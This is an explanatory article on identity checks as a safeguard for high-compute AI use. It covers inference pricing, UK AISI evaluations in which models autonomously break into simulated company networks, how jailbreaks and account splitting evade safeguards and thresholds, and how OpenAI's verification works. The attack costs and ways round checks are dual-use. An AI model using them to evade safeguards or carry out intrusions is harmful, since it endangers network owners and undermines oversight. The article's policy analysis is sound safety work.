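# Identity checks for access to high-compute AI modes as a safeguard against misuse

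## High-compute modes, identity checks and what can be restricted

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell access to models that can write software, find flaws in it and assist with biology research, abilities that are also useful to people who intend harm. Since 2025, developers have increasingly asked customers to prove their identity with an identity document, a selfie or company registration papers before giving them access to the most capable models or loosening restrictions on their use. The practice comes from banking, where the law requires institutions to identify customers and assess the risk they pose, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC).

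AI models produce some of their strongest results when they use far more computation than usual on a single task. Heavy use of computation is therefore one point at which a developer could ask for identification. Knowing what the computation is and how developers charge for it helps in judging whether that is a good choice.

### Inference compute and its price

Training a model takes a great deal of computation. Running the trained model takes further computation for each task, called inference compute or test-time compute. Developers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI charges customers one rate for the tokens they send and a higher rate for the tokens the model produces, with a discount for input the system has recently processed.

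A model can use more tokens on a problem in several ways. It can reason for longer before answering, writing out intermediate steps, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail. OpenAI hides this reasoning from the customer but bills it as output, and says it usually takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers set the amount of reasoning with an "effort" setting, which on some models runs from none to max. A model can also attempt the same problem many times in parallel and keep or combine the best results. The most expensive way is a long agent run, in which the model works through a task step by step with software tools, often handing parts of it to copies of itself called subagents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, describes engineering runs that last for days and involve hundreds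 of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a customer's bill grows with the number of tokens. At those prices, a customer who sends a 2,000-token request and receives a 300-token answer pays 2 cents for the request and 1.5 cents for the answer.

- With 300 tokens of reasoning, the exchange costs about 5 cents.
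- With 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it costs about $1.54.
- Ten parallel attempts at that length cost about $15.
- An agent run in which 200 subagents each produce half a million tokens costs $5,000, before any charge for input.

The last bill is about 100,000 times the first, and the price per token has not moved.

Money is only a rough measure of what a customer gets. On OpenAI's business price list, output from its cheapest GPT-6 model costs a hundredth as much as output from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also reports that Astra did better than earlier models on several evaluations at a lower estimated cost per task, because it needed substantially fewer output tokens. A fixed sum therefore tends to buy more ability over time, which complicates any rule written in dollars or tokens.

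### Misuse and the ordinary safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind approaches these risks. It defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It focuses mainly on severe harm, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or helping an amateur obtain and deploy a biological agent.

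Developers usually layer several defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding harmless answers over harmful ones. This training appears to have a fairly shallow effect, and people regularly get around it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass the refusals. So developers also run classifiers, separate models that scan requests and answers for signs of danger. To save money, a developer can run a small classifier on all traffic and send only the uncertain cases to a larger one. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the system can end the conversation, steer the model towards refusing or pass the request to a weaker model. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, though they dispute whether any current method actually removes it.

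All of these depend heavily on the content of the request, which often reveals little about the user's purpose in dual-use work, meaning work with both legitimate and harmful purposes. A request to find an exploitable flaw in a web server may read the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains the server or from someone planning to break into it. A classifier that judges only the text would then have to block both or help both. Knowing who is asking could separate the two, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a misuse detector might consider background information about the user, though they note that KYC checks cause friction. A passport shows a person's name but not their intentions, so Shah and colleagues would combine it with a statement of intended use and with monitoring to see whether later requests match that statement.

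### Four things a developer can restrict

A developer can require identification for access to a model, a high-compute setting or relaxed safeguards, or for spending above a certain total. Real products combine these requirements, but each one stops different people.

Restricting a model is the simplest option. Customers who haven't passed the identity check can't use that model, even for small jobs, but they can use the rest of the catalogue. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, for example, the company may require verification before a customer can use certain models.

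A check on a high-compute setting would leave the model open to everyone and apply only when a customer requests much more computation. OpenAI's "pro" mode is one such setting. A programmer turns it on by changing one parameter in a request, and OpenAI charges for the additional tokens at the model's standard rates. The company's advice on when to use it covers the difficulty of the task, the delay and the cost. Whether a product counts as a setting or a model depends partly on how the company packages it. OpenAI's *o1-pro* describes a version of an older model, o1, that used more computation to give better answers. OpenAI listed it as a separate model, at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. A rule about models would therefore have covered o1-pro but could miss pro mode entirely.

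Relaxed safeguards give a customer more permission, but not necessarily more computation. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to paying customers generally, but Anthropic's system automatically sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company offers an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work only to organizations it has verified, yet Mythos 5 has the same specifications and price as Fable 5.

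The clearest design for a limit on total use comes from cloud computing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to identify their largest customers, meaning those whose total purchases pass a set number of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations, so they could apply the rule without looking at customers' code or data. They would track each customer's running total and start the identity check before it reached the threshold. Egan and Heim were concerned with the training of powerful new models and left out inference compute, but the mechanism would be easy to apply to inference because AI developers already count every token for billing.

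These choices would affect different users. Someone who asks one short question about a dangerous pathogen spends only a few cents, so a spending threshold would not apply to them. Neither would a check on pro mode, but a classifier looking for the topic might flag the question. A software company that uses hundreds of subagents to modernise its own code could pass a threshold of a few thousand dollars in one run without asking for anything a classifier ought to flag. An attacker who runs standard mode thousands of times would avoid a check on pro mode, but could still pass a spending threshold unless they spread the work over many accounts.

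### From GPT-2 to vetted users

Developers were restricting who could use their models well before they checked identity documents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. In May OpenAI released a somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with partners in the AI and security communities, so for a few months access to the strongest version depended on who the user was.

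OpenAI called this gradual approach staged release, and admitted from the start that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for discussion. After nine months OpenAI published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence for either side of the argument, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The episode also showed that a developer cannot take back a published model once people have downloaded it.

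OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. OpenAI began with a private test group and said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or similar purposes. VentureBeat quoted the company's explanation that harmful uses are hard to predict, so it seemed safer to start with an API and widen access over time than to publish the model and be unable to adjust access later.

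Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, turned this practice into a general approach. Under structured access, people use an AI system at arm's length, usually through the cloud. The developer must restrict what they can do with it and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Every identity check discussed here relies on that arrangement, because a developer can demand a document from somebody who needs its servers but not from somebody running a downloaded copy at home. Solaiman describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with the developer giving up some control at each step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places this work alongside Shevlane's.

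Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal added checks like those banks make on their customers. Cloud companies would collect a large customer's registration details, its directors' names and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). They would also ask what the computing power was for, check the customer against government lists and report high-risk cases.

The banking precedent also shows how people can evade a reporting threshold. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Egan and Heim expected the same from buyers of computation, who could divide a project into pieces or spread it across several suppliers. Suppliers could catch some of this by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.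 Egan and Heim also conceded that some less advanced models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much computation to train. Their threshold would miss these models, which they left to other safeguards.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues described how an AI developer might vet its users by asking for government-issued identification, searching lists of known terrorists and reviewing a person's past requests. The developer could then keep two versions of a model, with and without the dangerous ability, and give only vetted users access to the full version through a separate, secured route. Or it could offer the full version widely and check for permission only when someone tried to use the dangerous ability, which would let more people benefit from the model. They also borrow a warning sign from finance and treat a jump in a customer's use beyond what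 the developer expected as a reason to look more closely. They do not propose heavy use as the point at which to ask for identification. In the same month, Singh (2025) reported that OpenAI was considering mandatory identity checks for organizations that wanted some of its upcoming models.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats today's tiers of access as a consolidation of what began with GPT-2. The main concern it raises is accountability, including who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access.

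That worry grows with the number of people a check affects. Egan and Heim could promise a light burden because they suggested starting at the computation used to train a model like GPT-4, which they put at about $50 million, and only a handful of projects were that large. An agent run that worries a security team might cost only a few thousand dollars, and a threshold low enough to include it would also cover ordinary software firms and university laboratories. The case for checking identity at that level depends on whether serious misuse requires heavy use of inference compute, and on whether developers can run the check without placing an unfair burden on other heavy users.

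## How much extra inference compute helps a misuser

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where testers can give a model a target, leave it to work for hours and then check whether it broke in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of this work. Evaluators normally cap the tokens a model may use on a task, which keeps tests cheap and easy to compare. Until late 2025 the cap rarely changed the result, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026 AISI reported that this was no longer true of the newest models.

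### AISI's tests

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on hacking tasks from its own private collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in an agent run. These limits are 10 to 50 times higher than evaluators usually set. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, both also used software that condensed the history of a long run.

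In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares AISI's cyber results with tests in software engineering, mathematics and medicine. The cyber tests were 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. Ten models made five attempts at each task, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests don't show where improvement stops. With 71 tasks, 8% is only about six tasks. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show the upward trend but too small to estimate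 the true success rates precisely.

AISI also uses success rates to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it should complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' estimated horizon rises about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, when the token budget rises 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it probably extends a fitted curve beyond anything AISI tested. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more.

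Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI approximates such intrusions with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model it tested completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens.

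Having 30 million tokens didn't guarantee success. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10. The range was easier than many real networks because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network.

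### Two formulas for buying success

A misuser can spend extra compute on one long attempt or on many separate ones. AISI's logarithmic trend gives a simple formula for the long attempt:

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

The logarithm counts doublings, b is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds, and a sets the starting level. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. With tokens counted in millions, a is about −0.4. Extending the same illustrative line gives:

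- 35% at 100 million tokens
- 46% at 400 million tokens
- 50% at about 650 million tokens

The first 25-point gain takes 48 million extra tokens, and the next 20 points take about 600 million. Someone who can use 50 million tokens can therefore already get most of the improvement within practical reach. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since it would eventually predict success rates above 100%.

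For separate attempts, the formula is:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, if p is 0.05, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. With 45 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 90%.

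A low success rate in a safety test can therefore be misleading. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so a tester who stops after ten attempts will probably record no successes. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how independent they are. Suppose a model averages a 5% success rate because it can always break into one target in 20 and never into the other 19. An attacker who picks a target at random then has a 5% chance of success, however many times they repeat the attack on it. Real models probably fall between this case and full independence, since attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reasons.

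The two formulas also imply different ways to use a fixed token budget. In the example above, one run of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, while 25 separate runs of 2 million tokens would succeed at least once 72% of the time if they were independent. McFadyen and colleagues tested this outside cybersecurity by splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts. The gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points on the three benchmarks where a model works with tools over many steps, which resemble hacking more than a written exam does. It was smaller for newer models, and a few did worse because each short attempt ran out of tokens before making much progress. The 72% is therefore probably too high for long attacks. Making 25 attempts against a live target would also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

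### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI looked for a relationship between the difficulty of a task and the compute it requires. It took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI abilities. For each task it found the smallest number of tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded, and compared that with the time a skilled person would need. The results roughly followed a power law:

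tokens = c × (human time)^β

The exponent β was between about 0.7 and 1.0, and c is a constant that depends on the kind of task. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if β is 1, and about five times as many if β is 0.7. Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, it thinks the work itself requires much of this minimum and that wasteful agents explain only part of it.

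If, for example, a one-hour task needs 1.5 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need between 12 million and 30 million. The upper end matches the minimum budget for The Last Ones. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Those round figures grow more than proportionally with task length, which implies an exponent above 1, so they are only a rough guide.

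The pattern may be different in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models with strong human solvers on mathematical programming puzzles. GPT-5.4's token use grew with human solving time raised to the power 0.64, so a puzzle that took people twice as long needed only 56% more tokens. The fit included only puzzles the model solved at least half the time, so it left out those that were too hard for it.

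New models can also reduce the compute needed for dangerous work, so a budget that seems necessary now may be necessary only for this year's models. In the tests behind its time horizons, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. At millions of tokens per hour of human work, these tasks should have required far more tokens than the cap allowed.

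### What a long attack costs

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and are shown with AISI's earlier figures for its isolated hacking tasks.

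| Test | Length of run | Cost of model use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks, average | Up to 50 million tokens | About $10 | AISI |
| Isolated tasks, most expensive | Up to 50 million tokens | Under $60 | AISI |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | $50 | Constantin |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | $168 | Constantin |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | $429 | Constantin |

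The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A customer using the public version would face safeguards and perhaps a security team.

OpenAI's list prices from November 2026 give similar costs. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only $0.40 per million for input the system has recently processed. That discount matters a great deal for agents, which send much of their earlier work back to the model at every step. As an illustration, suppose a 100-million-token run uses 90 million discounted input tokens, 8 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens. These would cost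 $36, $64 and $80, for a total of only $180. Without the discount, the same run would cost $864.

By the same arithmetic, 30 million tokens cost $54. A person paid $50 an hour would earn $1,000 for the 20 hours AISI allots to The Last Ones.

A misuser also pays for failed attempts. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. This figure usually falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed. It rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker trying to save money would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start again.

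Cost alone therefore deters almost nobody who wants to attack one particular company. Skill is probably a bigger obstacle, since the attacker still has to set up the agent, get into the network and find a model that won't refuse. Money may matter more to a group that attacks indiscriminately. Attacking ten thousand networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million, which gives the group a reason to look for weaker targets that need less compute. For single attacks, a spending threshold would have to be below $200 to catch even the median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra.

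These costs are also falling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's, but its price per token was only 20% lower. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, the newer one needed about half as many.

### Where extra compute helps less

Results were very different on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of all six models they tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added about 0.3 points on average.

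AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when a model can check its own work. An agent attacking a server gets immediate feedback on whether its exploit ran and can correct it and try again, while a model giving medical advice gets no comparable feedback. The software in the cyber tests provided such feedback by notifying the model when it had completed a task.

Using more tokens in one long run barely improved HealthBench results, but splitting the budget into ten separate runs and counting only the best answer raised the share of good answers from 50% to 78%. This helps only if somebody can tell which answer is best, which an expert might be able to do but a novice probably couldn't. Models also sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

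The curve can also be flat because the usual token budget is already large enough to capture most of the gain. This was the case on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, where nearly doubling the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

Attack and defence tasks in cybersecurity may also respond differently to extra inference compute. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran AI agents on 39 hacking challenges and on 31 questions from a public exercise in which analysts investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They measured success against dollars spent, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They also checked how many of the finished runs would have succeeded within $0.80.

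On the hacking challenges, the larger limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 19 percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, went from 76% to 86%. GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points because it had already solved most of the challenges for under $0.80. Its average cost per solved challenge was $1.16.

For the investigations, Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The model made more searches, but it had often missed the important log entry early on and kept looking in the wrong place. They conclude that defensive work depends more on disciplined use of tools than on budget size.

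That conclusion is weaker than it appears. It rests heavily on one model, and a limit on messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts in the larger run. GPT-5.5 gained about 7 points from extra spending on the investigations, which was more than it gained on the hacking challenges. The exercise is also old and public, and three of the models earned about half the points from the questions alone, without looking at any logs, so the test may have partly measured memory.

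Defenders also have uses for large compute budgets. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now use more tokens to find the flaws in a system than attackers will use to exploit them. Searching your own software for flaws is much the same work as attacking it, so it should benefit from compute in the same way, though investigating a break-in afterwards is a different job. If Breunig is right, some of the heaviest users of compute in cybersecurity will be defenders.

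### The thin evidence on biology

Biology is the other main worry for AI developers, but there is much less evidence about it. None of the seven benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues examined tests whether extra compute helps someone make a biological weapon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, but that comparison doesn't show how the scores change with the token budget.

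Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects, rose by about 12 percentage points when the token budget increased from 64,000 to 5 million. More inference compute may therefore help with some difficult scientific questions. But the gain was about 15 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and about 8 when it didn't. Someone working on a pathogen would mostly lack that feedback, because the real check is a laboratory experiment that can take days and fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice. Tasks that a computer can check, such as some kinds of molecular design, could benefit more.

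HealthBench suggests that extra compute does little to improve advice that nobody can check quickly, but it tests ordinary medical conversations, so it does not measure how much extra compute helps with weapons work. The link between high compute and danger is well supported in cybersecurity but largely untested in biology.

### Which kinds of misuse need high compute

Long, autonomous attacks on company networks most clearly require heavy use. They involve many steps, the agent can check whether each one worked, and no model succeeded on The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Finding and exploiting difficult software flaws probably also requires heavy use, although some attempts on individual flaws may succeed with far fewer tokens.

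Short tasks need very little inference compute. If a person could write a fraudulent email or a small piece of malicious code in a few minutes, the power law suggests that a model would need thousands of tokens, which cost cents. The same goes for answering a single dangerous question about a pathogen.

A skilled attacker can plan the operation themselves, break it into small jobs and use the model only for the parts they find slow. Each request would then be short, even if the total compute over several weeks was large. Autonomous high-compute runs are most useful to attackers who lack the skill or time to do this, or who want to run several attacks at once.

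Even for long attacks, the choice of model can matter more than the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successors completed it for a few hundred dollars or less.

Safeguards can matter as much as extra compute. When Kassianik and colleagues first gave GPT-5.6 Sol their hacking challenges, it refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9%. After their account passed an OpenAI verification check, it scored 87% with the same $2.10 spending limit. They caution that the check may not explain the whole difference, because other things may have changed between the two sets of runs. Still, the increase of 78 percentage points is about four times the largest gain they found from extra spending.

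## How a developer verifies a person or an organization

For a misuser, passing a verification check can be worth more than a larger budget, so a lot depends on what the check establishes. A developer would like to know four things about a customer:

- identity: which real person or company is asking
- affiliation: whether the person belongs to the organization they name and may act for it
- professional purpose: whether their work calls for the access they want
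- intent: what they will actually do with it

Documents are good evidence of identity and reasonable evidence of affiliation. They are weak evidence of purpose and almost no evidence of intent.

### From the prompt to the decision

Suppose an engineer at a small security company wants an OpenAI model that the company's account can't use. The engineer first sees a prompt or an error message. Depending on the product, OpenAI may ask for identity verification, business verification or both. OpenAI also asks for identification for other reasons, so a prompt doesn't mean that it suspects wrongdoing. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news article from June 2026, describes ChatGPT users who must send a selfie or an identity document because a model has flagged them as possible minors.

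The engineer next photographs an identity document. *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a walkthrough by the software company ax Inc., shows the applicant choosing a country and document type, photographing the document and then going through a face check. OpenAI requires an original, unexpired physical document from a country on its supported list. It refuses scans, screenshots and digital driving licences, presumably because files are easier to edit or share than cards. If the document is genuine, this step establishes that a government issued it to somebody with that name and date of birth, but not that the engineer is that person.

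The selfie addresses this gap. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, an April 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how such checks typically work. The verification company compares the details on the document with official databases and other information the user has supplied. The user takes one or more selfies, and software checks for signs of a live person and compares the face with the portrait on the document. The face comparison gives a degree of similarity, so a stricter cut-off admits fewer lookalikes but rejects more genuine users. A good match links the document to the person who was in front of the camera at that moment, but someone else may use the account afterwards and may even have paid that person to take the selfie.

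For the business check, the engineer gives the company's legal name, address and tax or registration number, and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these details with business registers or tax records, and may ask for documents showing that the engineer has authority to act for the company. Passing shows that the company legally exists and, if OpenAI asked for proof of authority, that the engineer can represent it. It doesn't show that the company does real security work, and a person planning an attack can register a company too. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud providers would also have collected the names of a customer's ultimate owners, which aren't on OpenAI's list of what to prepare.

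OpenAI may also run what it calls compliance or risk screening, but it hasn't published the criteria. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that the company had already introduced screening against sanctions lists with help from Persona, its identity-check vendor. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of a person's device when that person wants relaxed cybersecurity safeguards. Most people planning their first attack would pass these checks, because their names would match no list and nothing about their accounts would look suspicious.

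OpenAI then approves the application, declines it or asks for more information. This decision is separate from Persona's check of the documents. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum user reports receiving a "Verification Successful" message from Persona in August 2025, then finding that OpenAI had denied access. A year later, an applicant in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* completed Persona's form, but OpenAI recorded the verification as failed and still listed the account as eligible to apply. The applicant acknowledged that finishing the form doesn't prove Persona approved the documents.

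These are individual complaints. OpenAI doesn't give reasons for particular decisions or let its support staff override them, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal came from a blurred photograph, a sanctions match or a software fault. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew cybersecurity access from some individuals after correcting an error in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

Passing the check for one product or workspace doesn't necessarily unlock another. Customers who fail it keep the access they already had, so a misuser loses little by trying once, unless the attempt itself draws OpenAI's attention to the account.

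### Why documents cannot show intent

By this point the engineer has shown who they are and perhaps whom they work for, and their job makes it plausible that they need to look for security flaws. But they could use the same model and similar requests to test a client's network with permission or a stranger's network without it. Permission applies to a particular system for a particular period, so even a signed testing contract would cover only part of what they might do. OpenAI tells approved cybersecurity users to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test, but it can't determine from an identity document whether a given request meets that condition.

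Someone who was honest when checked can later take a bribe, fall out with an employer or lose control of the account. A statement of intended use is also easy to invent, so it gives little assurance without the later monitoring that Shah and colleagues propose.

A check can still reduce the proportion of misusers if they pass less often than honest applicants do:

odds of misuse after the check = odds before × (share of misusers who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

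Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants plan misuse, and that half of those 10 and 95% of the honest applicants pass the check. The check stops five misusers and about 500 honest people. About 1 in 1,900 approved applicants plans misuse, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all applicants. If misusers have genuine passports and pass as often as honest applicants, the proportion stays at 1 in 1,000.

In that case, any benefit has to come from what happens after approval. People may behave better when a company knows their name, and the company can investigate or ban a person instead of only closing an account. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe made a similar case in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, comparing the check with the identity rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. In the same article, Avivah Litan, an analyst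 at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and wanted companies to monitor every exchange with the model for abnormal or criminal use. Each measure makes the other more useful, because monitoring can reveal misuse and a verified name lets the developer act against the person responsible.

### OpenAI's check since April 2025

OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization" status on a support page in April 2025, shortly before it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that verification would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, an identity document could verify only one organization every 90 days, and some organizations were not eligible.

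The first restrictions depended partly on how much a customer had already spent. OpenAI sorts API customers into five usage tiers, largely by past payments. Users in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reported the following limits for customers who hadn't verified:

| Customer or product | What OpenAI held back without verification |
|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | All use of o3 and o4-mini |
| Tiers 4 and 5 | Summaries of the models' reasoning |
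| All tiers | Streaming from o3 |
| All tiers, soon afterwards | The image model gpt-image-1 |

Streaming means receiving an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Under these rules, customers who had spent heavily needed identification for fewer things than new customers did. With a spending threshold, heavy spenders would need it for more things.

The restrictions became harder to explain when GPT-5 arrived later in 2025. In the forum thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini*, several users found that they could use GPT-5 without verification as long as they didn't stream its output, though others couldn't use GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or both at all. A user in *Why do some models require verification?* could use GPT-5.2 pro without verification but needed it for the older, ordinary GPT-5, which uses less inference compute. According to a reply in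 *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers also needed verification to see reasoning summaries from GPT-5 models.

Nobody in these threads could point to an official reason for restricting streaming. The reason may be that a classifier can examine a complete answer before the customer sees any of it, whereas part of a streamed answer has already arrived by the time the classifier flags it. Knowing who the customer is would then matter more for streamed answers. But this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why some unverified users couldn't use the models even with streaming turned off.

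By August 2026 OpenAI had tightened its limit on identity documents so that a person could verify only one account or organization, instead of about four organizations a year. Further attempts may lead to blocked access. The rules also describe the separate business check, which the April 2025 reports didn't mention.

OpenAI's current rules don't name any model or reasoning setting that requires verification. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of the "max" effort setting and pro mode for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 without mentioning an identity check, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a requirement for ordinary use of GPT-6. Customers may still need one, because OpenAI can ask for verification through a prompt without announcing it. Some of the 2025 restrictions may also remain on older models. The clearest requirement today is for Daybreak, the OpenAI programme that relaxes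 cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users. As far as the published rules show, identification depends on the product, feature or programme a customer wants, and heavy use of inference compute doesn't trigger it.

### Copying, countries and lasting bans

OpenAI may intend the check to prevent distillation as well as misuse. In distillation, a company collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and uses them to train its own. IT Brew cites a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Dataconomy suggested that the new check might be partly a response to this.

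Some details of the policy fit the aim of preventing copying. A company that harvests answers would want to spread the work over many accounts, and Wallstreetcn argues that the limit on each identity document was meant to stop mass registrations. Reasoning summaries would also be valuable to a rival because they partly reveal how the model reached its answers. The restriction on streaming fits less well, since a rival could collect the same text without streaming. A policy aimed mainly at copying also would not have let the highest-spending customers use o3 without identification, because a company harvesting answers on a large scale would soon become one of them.

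The check also helps OpenAI enforce its geographical limits. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in early 2025 it announced it was removing accounts in China and North Korea that it believed people were using for surveillance and influence operations. Disguising a location with a virtual private network is easier than producing a genuine identity document from a supported country. The check depends on which country issued the document, and OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorization cards, so a foreigner living in a supported country may still pass.

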